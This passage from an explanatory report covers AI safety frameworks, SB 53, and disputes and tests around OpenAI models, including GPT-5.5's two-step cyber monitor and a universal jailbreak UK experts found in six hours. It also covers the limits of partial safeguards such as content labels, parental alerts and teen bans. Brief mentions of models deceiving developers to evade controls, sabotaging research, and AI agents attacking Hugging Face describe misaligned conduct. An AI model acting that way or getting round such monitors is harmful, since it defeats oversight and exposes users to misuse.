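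The companies chose the launch dates of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. No law or public promise set those dates, so the companies could have waited for the safety documents. The reports show that the models came out first, but they don't explain why the documents weren't ready.

### Grading the frameworks

A framework's publication date doesn't show what the framework commits a company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave a supporting quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them.

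Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
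| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling is three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices, without waiting for new science. The gap is widest in governance, where older industries already have structures to copy, such as an audit department or a risk officer with authority over product teams.

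Few companies had adopted these models. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Internal auditors work for the developer, so even a full score on that criterion wouldn't amount to independent verification. METR's survey, which records only whether a topic appears, found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks. The two results are compatible because a company can say it intends to explore outside oversight without committing to it.

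Much of the wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Most of the frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a framework doesn't say what level of risk is too high, nobody can show that the company has exceeded it.

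Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Scoring involves judgement, and one of the graders, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that the criteria come from. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They didn't compare companies that hurried with companies that took their time, so the grades can't show whether the summit date made the frameworks thin. The simplest alternative explanation is that nobody yet knew how to write a good framework.

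More time hasn't obviously helped. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on a broader range of safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute found in its July 2026 grading that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models became more powerful. Anthropic again came first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

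### What California has required since January 2026

Kodama and Chen explain that the strictest rules in SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, apply to a company that has used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The company's framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its models from theft, and the company must follow the framework once it is published.

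The law also sets deadlines for reporting. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report violations, which should make hidden defects more likely to be disclosed.

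None of these deadlines requires a safeguard to work by a given date. A company can satisfy the publication rule by publishing a document, and xAI did so just before the California law took effect. In a new framework dated December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the law. It had missed its own promised date by more than three months. This fits the idea that developers take legal dates more seriously than dates they set themselves, but it is only one case, and by December xAI had an earlier version to build on.

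Making a company's promises binding also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its existing policy was the most detailed in the industry. Yet just before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the legal requirement. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed that policy's central commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

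Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. In his account, though, a launch date can affect a safety decision even when every test takes place on time, because the people who interpret the results know that a bad one could delay the launch.

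Gallagher argues that laws such as SB 53 set few firm standards for what a framework must contain, include no independent check on whether a company has followed it, and don't stop a company from weakening commitments that become inconvenient. Gallagher adds that an audit wouldn't help much if the framework demanded little. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. In Gallagher's article, policy analyst Dean Ball sees the law's flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to fix the right standards. The EU's code of practice goes further than SB 53 by asking signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators for new models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within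 72 hours and more detailed frameworks than California does.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

A month after SB 53 took effect, a dispute arose over what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as "High" for cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model at that level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it.

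The Midas Project says the classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report for the model that it was "activating associated safeguards". Gallagher notes that on page 29 of the report, OpenAI acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

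According to Gallagher, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. Two outside critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the clause and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

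OpenAI's reading is sensible as safety policy. A model that can't act independently for long has less opportunity to do damage on its own, so safeguards against such damage matter less. But OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards become mandatory only when a model has an ability that the company can't reliably test for. A cautious developer could treat the condition as met until it has better evidence, but OpenAI released the model.

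OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published two months later, uses the same reasoning. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the misalignment or long-range autonomy needed for risks such as sabotaging the company's research. It based this on indirect tests and on the model's observed difficulty staying on course during internal use, which provide some evidence but less than a direct test would.

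The dispute doesn't concern a missed legal or promised date. OpenAI chose the launch date, and the sources don't show that the date influenced how the company read the clause. If the Preparedness Framework is also the document that binds OpenAI under SB 53, a breach could bring a fine. But Gallagher says no independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a launch, so the developer's interpretation stands by default.

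### GPT-5.5 and the version that testers couldn't check

The GPT-5.5 case concerns whether safeguards worked, rather than whether the rules required them. OpenAI published the system card on April 23, 2026, and again classified the model as High for cybersecurity. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a two-step monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, then a slower model judges each response and blocks those that are too dangerous. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and lets verified security professionals apply for fewer restrictions.

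These protections mattered because GPT-5.5 showed considerable hacking ability in testing. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the simulation, judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could attack well-protected companies.

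The institute also tested the safeguards against misuse. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Six hours of work would put off a casual user, but probably not a criminal group. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final set-up because the version it had received had a configuration problem.

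OpenAI had other evidence about the final version from separate tests, in which outside experts also looked for ways around the cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak these experts had found and verified. This is useful, but blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding new ones. The claim also covers only the jailbreaks from those tests, so it doesn't show whether the one the institute found still worked.

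The biological tests left a smaller gap of the same kind. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9. Both differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluation on that model. SecureBio hadn't systematically tested how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks. OpenAI tested this itself and says the launch version blocked the serious biological jailbreaks that its tests had found.

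SecureBio's testing lasted six weekdays, while the EU code recommends giving evaluators twenty business days of access. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because evaluators may have access for longer than they spend testing. The code also wasn't yet enforceable in April.

The configuration problem could have happened on any schedule, and the system card doesn't suggest that haste caused it. But OpenAI chose to release the model before the institute had repeated its test, and no law or public promise required it to launch that week. The first jailbreak had taken six hours to find, so a retest might not have caused a long delay, although OpenAI would also have had to correct the configuration and find time with the testers. Instead, an internal OpenAI advisory group concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

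OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing both the institute's success and the failed verification in its system card. A less open company might have written only that government experts had tested the safeguards. Customers who read the card know that nobody at the institute had confirmed the repair, though most customers never read a system card.

### Embedded assessors and "employee-like access"

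One way to avoid such gaps is to have outside evaluators at the company all the time, instead of inviting them in before each launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something like this in September 2026, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. He made the promise after details emerged of how the company's AI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has since announced the programme, but many safety researchers thought it fell far short of what he had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

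Staff from four outside organisations will become "embedded assessors" at OpenAI, each focusing on particular aspects of safety. They will have access to some internal models, training processes and employees, and can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

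The critics object mostly to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to and what they can read. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a rushed test, as insiders did with GPT-4o, may well stay silent under that rule.

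Tomek Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He knows the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He also has a grievance, since he was one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed before the announcement.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and have a way to get statements from the company about what they learn informally. The point about standards is fair, since hardly anyone has tried this before. Without standards or a definition of "employee-like", nobody can say precisely how far the programme falls short. But an ordinary employee can presumably message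 a colleague without asking permission, so on a plain reading of the term, the assessors have less access than Altman offered.

Even limited access could improve on occasional testing before a launch. An assessor already inside the company might notice a faulty configuration early enough for engineers to fix it, or could test the final safeguards as soon as they are finished. That depends on whether the scope OpenAI sets for each organisation includes checking the final version, and on whether OpenAI would delay a launch until the check was done.

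## Does a partial safeguard protect people, or mislead them about their protection?

Most people who rely on a safeguard never read the documents that describe its gaps. A partial safeguard can reduce harm, but it increases harm if people overestimate it and take enough extra risks to outweigh its protection. Experiments on content labels show that people draw wrong conclusions from incomplete protection, although the effects are mostly small. The concern that parental controls mislead people in the same way is based mainly on expert opinion.

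### How extra risk can cancel out protection

Total harm depends on how often people do something risky and how much harm each use causes on average. Suppose a safeguard removes a share p of the harm per use, and people respond by increasing their risky use by a share b. The safeguard then increases total harm when

**(1 − p)(1 + b) > 1**

If a filter removes 30% of the harm per use and risky use grows by 20%, total harm falls by 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). If risky use grows by 50%, total harm is 5% higher than it was without the filter (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). The two effects cancel when risky use grows by about 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43).

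| Share of harm removed per use | Increase in risky use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Weak safeguards are the easiest to cancel out, because even a small increase in risky use can offset the harm they prevent. Users can't see how well a safeguard works, so their behaviour depends on how well they believe it works. A company that makes a weak filter sound strong may lead users to take more risks without improving the filter.

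An average can also hide the people the safeguard fails. Suppose the 30% comes from a filter that covers 60% of accounts and halves the harm on those. If everyone's risky use grows by 20%, harm falls by 40% on the covered accounts but rises by 20% on the others. Total harm still falls by 16%, so the safeguard is worth having, but people on uncovered accounts would have been better off if they had known it didn't apply to them.

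We can't tell from the formula how large b is in practice. The formula also includes only harm, although people may benefit from the extra use.

### What readers infer from a missing warning

People can misjudge their protection even if they take no extra risks. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied how readers interpret a news headline that has no warning when other headlines do. The missing warning could mean that fact-checkers approved the headline or that they never looked at it.

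A hypothetical reader thinks that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine 40% of all headlines and tag every false one they find. Of 100 headlines, she expects 50 true ones and 30 false ones to have no tag. She therefore gives an untagged headline a 62.5% chance of being true, rather than the 50% she would give it if there were no tags.

Her reasoning is sound, and the tags help her if she is right about the coverage. She believes untagged false headlines more but disbelieves tagged ones, so her average belief in a false headline drops from 50% to 37.5%. But if fact-checkers examine only 10% of headlines, that average rises to about 56%. In this example, partial coverage increases her belief in false headlines only because she overestimates the coverage.

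Pennycook and colleagues ran two experiments with American volunteers recruited online. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of a false headline by about 0.032. Participants who saw tags also rated the untagged headlines, both true and false, about 0.011 higher than a group that saw no tags. This increase was tiny, but about a third as large as the effect of the warning. Of the participants who were asked, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines.

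The second experiment involved 1,568 people who were willing to share political content on social media. It used a more noticeable tag, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when none were tagged. When some were tagged, the figure was 16.1% for the tagged headlines and 36.2% for the untagged false ones.

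The tags still did more good than harm. Weighting the two groups by size gives a sharing rate of about 21% for all false headlines, well below 29.8%. If fact-checkers had tagged fewer than about a third of the false headlines, and both effects had stayed the same size, overall sharing would have increased. But the effects might well change with coverage, because a reader who knows that fact-checkers examine very few headlines has less reason to trust an untagged one.

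Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When they stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE" as well, participants could tell that a headline with no stamp was unchecked, and the extra willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared and slightly reversed. The equivalent for a parental alert would be a clear notice on any account where alerts aren't yet working.

### Do unlabelled AI images and text gain credibility?

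Labels on AI-generated content raise the same problem, since no platform can label all of it. Experiments suggest that labelling some images makes unlabelled images in general slightly more credible. The evidence is weaker for unlabelled AI images in particular, and one large study of text headlines found no such effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also raised belief in the events shown in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

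Most of that gain may be harmless. Real photographs gained 0.024, which is a benefit if people were too suspicious of them before. Unlabelled AI images gained only 0.011, which could be due to chance. The sample was too small to show whether the gains for the two kinds of image differ.

A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Its explanation is that seeing labelled images makes people assume unlabelled ones are real, but also makes them more sceptical of images generally, and the two reactions roughly cancel out. If that is right, the result could vary by platform, depending on which reaction is stronger.

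*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. In one condition, only half of the AI-generated headlines had labels. The labels had no statistically significant effect on how participants rated the unlabelled headlines. People may assume a human wrote a headline unless told otherwise, in which case a missing label would not change their judgment.

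### A label can answer the wrong question

Even complete labelling can mislead people, because a label showing how an image was made doesn't show whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the US in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Participants judged news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels with some mistakes.

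Labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI images, raising the share of correct judgments from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding what was true.

Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a score on which zero means that someone can't tell them apart. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The overall effect would also depend on what people see. The researchers showed participants true and false claims with both kinds of image. Labels would have more chances to help in a social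 media feed full of AI fakes.

Two other studies show that the benefit of a label depends on the harm it is meant to address. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in its two experiments, and made people somewhat less willing to share the posts. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, which shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average. Of the participants told who or what had written the message, 92% believed the label, but it did not significantly change how far their views moved. A law that requires such labels may therefore tell people where a message came from without protecting them from its influence.

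### Do parents know what their controls cover?

Many parents don't know whether their children use chatbots, let alone which conversations a safeguard covers. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 American parents of teenagers, about half said their teenager used chatbots and more than a quarter were unsure, according to *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots*. Only four in ten had talked with their teenager about using them.

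A Family Online Safety Institute survey of more than 4,000 parents and children in the US and Australia found a similar gap (FOSI, 2026). Among parents, 27% said their child had used generative AI in the past week, but 38% of children said they had. *Balancing risk and reward* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also describes gaps between what parents believe and what children report. eSafety says nearly all Australian parents discuss online safety with their children, but only 11% discuss how people can use or misuse generative AI.

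A parent who doesn't know about a chatbot has no reason to set up its controls. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, told PolitiFact that chatbot controls work only if the parent and child are both logged in and have connected their accounts. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing describes online safety tools for children as underused, hard to navigate, often ineffective and scattered across dozens of platforms.

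*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that parents worried about some kinds of conversation that existing controls neglect. They wanted to see and moderate individual conversations, with settings that suit the child's age. Giving parents this access would reduce teenagers' privacy, and a teenager who expects a parent to read everything might stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that the parent doesn't know about.

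It is less clear whether parents supervise less once they have switched controls on. The idea is plausible, and it would make b large in the formula. But surveys like these can't test it, because parents who use controls may have been more watchful to begin with. A better test would offer the controls to a random half of a group of families, then compare how closely the two halves supervise their children. Experts are concerned that chatbot controls make parents complacent, but without that kind of evidence, the effect remains unmeasured.

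FOSI's figures give some reason to doubt that parents leave supervision to software. Among families whose children have smartphones, 68% had at least one household rule about using them, while 49% had parental controls on the device. Parents have to enforce rules themselves, so most of these families were still doing some supervision, although a bedtime rule does little to reveal what a child tells a chatbot.

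### Trust in the product, the company and the government

Among families in FOSI's survey who used parental controls, between 81% and 86% of parents and children said the controls worked, depending on the type. Yet only 27% of parents and 41% of children thought technology companies were effective at protecting children from harmful content.

These answers can be consistent, because the first question was about particular controls that families used and the second was about an industry's overall performance. Satisfaction with a control is also weak evidence that it works, because parents can't tell when an alert should have arrived but didn't.

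The Internet Watch Foundation's *Why We Need to Speak with One Voice on Children’s Online Safety* describes research with more than 9,500 parents in Britain, the US, France, Poland and the Netherlands. Parents felt they were carrying too much of the burden, and that neither technology companies nor political systems were doing enough. Both surveys covered technology companies in general, so they don't show how much parents trust AI developers.

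Trust in a product affects how much risk people take while using it. Trust in the company affects whether they believe its next announcement, and trust in the regulator affects whether they assume that somebody has checked. A developer that admits a weakness, as OpenAI did when it disclosed the failed check of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, might reduce trust in the product but increase trust in the company. That would be good, because users would rely less on the safeguard and have more reason to believe what the company says about it.

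Low trust in a safeguard is sometimes justified, so it is not always a problem for the developer to fix with better publicity. Parents who doubted ChatGPT's first crisis alerts were right to, since some arrived more than a day late. Distrust does harm when the safeguard is better than people think, for example if a parent ignores a correct alert. When the safeguard is weak, distrust keeps people careful, which makes a partial measure more likely to reduce total harm. X's restrictions on Grok's public account helped victims even though the chatbot still made sexualised images privately. Someone who knew this could welcome the restrictions without relying on them.

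### What happens to trust when a safeguard makes mistakes?

People say that mistakes would damage their trust, but they may keep relying on a faulty safeguard if they don't notice its mistakes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people before their experiment. Participants feared that wrong or missing labels could undermine trust in the whole system, according to a summary by CISPA, the German research centre where several of the researchers work.

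In the experiment, people who saw some incorrect labels still relied on labels when judging posts with AI images. They were also worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people who saw only correct labels, as one would expect if they trusted AI images that were missing labels.

Altay and Gilardi found much the same with text. In one condition, they labelled only half of the AI-generated headlines and wrongly labelled half of the human-written ones. These labels lowered the ratings of AI headlines by 0.20 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.14 points when some labels were missing but none were wrong. The difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the mistakes made people ignore the labels. Labels, with or without mistakes, had no significant effect on participants' trust in news or journalists.

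Nobody told the participants that some labels were wrong, so these results don't show how people react when they discover a failure. A parent who learns that no alert arrived during a child's crisis would probably react far more strongly than someone who overlooks a wrong label on a headline. The experiments suggest that users won't reliably correct their own excessive trust, and that developers should tell them about known defects.

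There is some evidence that a clear explanation can correct a misunderstanding about a safeguard. Altay and Gilardi found that people assumed a headline labelled as AI-generated was entirely the work of a machine. When the researchers told participants that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label no longer significantly lowered ratings. These experiments didn't test whether an explanation, an apology or a repair would win back people after a safeguard had failed them.

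### The cost of acting too often

A safeguard that acts when it shouldn't also does harm, and developers under pressure may accept more of these errors to avoid press coverage of missed cases. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, wrongly labelling a human-written headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy by about 2 percentage points and people's willingness to share it by nearly 4. A correct label can also do harm. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of British adults instead of survey volunteers, found that people thought a text less accurate when it carried an AI label.

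People can also suspect real photographs of being fake. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed their image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality lower and were less interested in its newsletter, by about 10 percentage points in each case, even when the photograph was real. On average, the choice of image and label made little difference to demand for the newsletter, so the harm came mainly from what people believed and not from the label itself.

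Age prediction can impose a heavier cost, because it restricts what a person can do. Consider a hypothetical chatbot with 1,000,000 adult users and 100,000 teenagers:

| Setting | Teenagers moved to the teen version | Adults moved there by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: catches 90% of teenagers, misjudges 5% of adults | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Cautious: catches 95% of teenagers, misjudges 15% of adults | 95,000 | 150,000 |

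The cautious setting protects another 5,000 teenagers but restricts another 100,000 adults, or 20 adults for each additional teenager. Even with the standard setting, more than a third of the people in the teen version are adults. Adults are so numerous that a low error rate still affects many of them.

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors can regain full access by sending a selfie. For many adults that is a small nuisance. Others may not want to send one, and would then have to accept a restricted service or leave for a rival, possibly one with weaker protections. The cautious setting may still be right if the teen version prevents serious harm, but a developer can't judge that without measuring how often adults are mistaken for minors and minors for adults. It would also need to know how many wrongly restricted adults regain access, and how many teenagers use the same process to get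 around the restrictions.

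## When is it better to release an unfinished safeguard than to wait?

An unfinished safeguard is usually worth releasing if people already use the product it protects, as long as the early release doesn't delay the finished version for too long. If the safeguard is meant to make a new feature safe, it is usually better to wait.

### The case for starting with a rough version

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products. They should release an early version, find its flaws and improve it. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, but the risks of AI are broader and vaguer. Many concern systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have no incidents to count. Karnofsky thinks mature methods could take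 decades, and that the realistic alternative to a rough policy today is usually no policy.

He was writing about safety frameworks two months before the Paris summit. Google had called its framework "exploratory", and OpenAI had marked its own "Beta".

The argument holds only if people don't mistake an early framework for the risk management of a mature industry, and if companies keep revising it. Karnofsky suggested that critics should focus less on rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. He acknowledged that companies had so far published few revisions. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which would benefit if critics judged rough frameworks less harshly.

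The main risk of releasing an unfinished safeguard is that the company never finishes it. Once a framework exists, the company no longer faces criticism for lacking one. xAI replaced its draft three months late and dropped several of the draft's limits, and Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 by removing the central commitment to pause. Since revisions can weaken a policy, counting them isn't enough to show progress. A better test is whether the company resolves the questions it left open, which it can't do by weakening the policy.

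Karnofsky's argument for publishing rough safety policies doesn't justify releasing dangerous models early. In an earlier article, Karnofsky (2024) discusses "if-then commitments", the promises in safety frameworks to delay a model if the required protections aren't in place. A company can therefore publish a rough policy and still hold back a model.

A year of improvement made OpenAI's alerts to parents faster but not reliable. In autumn 2025 they often arrived more than a day late. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group. Its researchers linked four teenagers' accounts to parents' accounts at least a day before asking ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parents' accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first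 questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents' accounts received nothing, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. Four accounts are too few to give a failure rate.

### Adding a safeguard to a product already in use

Suppose a product does the same amount of harm every week. The developer could release a partial safeguard today that removes a share p of the harm, or work only on the full version, which will be ready in w weeks and remove a larger share, f. Releasing the partial version takes engineers' time and delays the full version by s weeks.

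From week w + s onwards, the full version is running whichever option the developer chose, so only the weeks before then matter. Early release removes p of the harm in each of those w + s weeks. Waiting removes nothing for w weeks, then f in each of the remaining s weeks. Early release therefore reduces total harm if

**p(w + s) > s × f**

The table uses p = 0.3, f = 0.9 and w = 8. A value of 3.0 equals the harm the unprotected product causes in three weeks.

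| Delay to the full version (s) | Harm that early release prevents | Harm that waiting prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0 | Release early |
| 2 weeks | 3.0 | 1.8 | Release early |
| 4 weeks | 3.6 | 3.6 | No difference |
| 6 weeks | 4.2 | 5.4 | Wait |

A delay of four weeks cancels out the benefit of releasing early. If a company learns faster by trying out a rough version and so finishes sooner, as Karnofsky's argument suggests it might, the delay s is negative and early release is better both now and later.

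The formula assumes that the full version eventually arrives. Suppose early release causes no delay, but the developer might lose interest and abandon the full version once the partial one is out. Over a year, early release prevents 42 weeks' worth of harm if the full version arrives on time, and only 15.6 if it never arrives. Waiting prevents 39.6. On average, early release is better only if the chance of abandonment is below about 9%. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of early release, because a developer that waits might also give up.

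Harm can also vary over time. If it is worst at the beginning, as it may have been with Grok, the formula underestimates the value of a quick partial fix. But p may be smaller than the developer thinks, or even negative if people rely on the safeguard too much.

A trial can help measure p. Josh Golin, the executive director of Fairplay, told Engadget that features like OpenAI's parental alerts should go to a smaller group first. He wanted the test to check whether alerts improve outcomes for teenagers, as well as whether they are accurate. But other families would have to wait longer for alerts.

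### Opening a new feature

The formula doesn't apply to a feature that nobody can use yet, because waiting does no harm. With the same numbers, opening the feature today with the partial safeguard would cause 5.6 weeks' worth of harm by week eight (0.7 × 8), which only the feature's benefits could justify.

Waiting is especially valuable if the developer can't undo the release. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for the second time, saying it needed more safety tests (PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*). Anyone can download and keep a copy of an open-weight model, so OpenAI couldn't have fixed every copy later the way it can fix ChatGPT.

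### Limiting or switching off the product

If an existing product is doing harm, the developer can also restrict it or switch it off until the safeguard is ready. For example, Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, announced on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by November 25. The decision followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*) and growing pressure from lawmakers (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*).

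The company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit until the ban took effect. It also introduced a model that estimates a user's age partly from the kinds of characters they choose, as techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* explains.

Switching off a product can itself do harm. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that teenagers who detach from an AI companion too quickly may be at risk of self-harm or suicide. The professor was warning about the company's plan, even though its gradual limit gave teenagers four weeks to adjust.

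A ban on minors is also a partial safeguard, because it applies only to users the company identifies as minors. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* that no age-checking system is "even close to perfect". An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile. If harm is spread evenly among minors, a ban that reaches 70% of them prevents more than twice as much harm as a filter that removes 30% of the harm for everyone.

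There is little public evidence of how many minors Character.AI's ban reached. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). The attorneys general say that the ban covers only users the company accurately identifies as minors, that people can get around it, and that it doesn't apply to a feature called Stories (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). These are claims by officials, several of whom had investigated the company, not test results.

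According to the notice, users had created more than 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025. Those accounts are easy to restrict. The states argue that the company probably classified many other minors as adults, but outsiders don't know how many, so they can't calculate what share of minors the ban covers. Brinsa mentions a test in which a character had a sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. It isn't clear whether the test took place before or after the ban, so the result can't show that the ban failed.

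The ban may not have caused Character.AI's bankruptcy filing on October 12, 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports losses of $8 million to $9 million a month, driven by the costs of computing power and AI staff. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The states point out that a buyer could reverse the ban because it is voluntary, so they want any sale to include restrictions on open-ended chats for minors.

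Meta switched off less of its product. In January 2026 it said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters "until the updated experience is ready", but would leave them its general AI assistant. The pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but were probably teenagers according to Meta's age prediction. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports that the announcement came a week before a trial over the alleged harms of Meta's apps to children. The trial may have influenced the timing, but Meta set no date for bringing the characters back, so it didn't have to rush the update to meet a deadline of its own.

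### ChatGPT's adult mode

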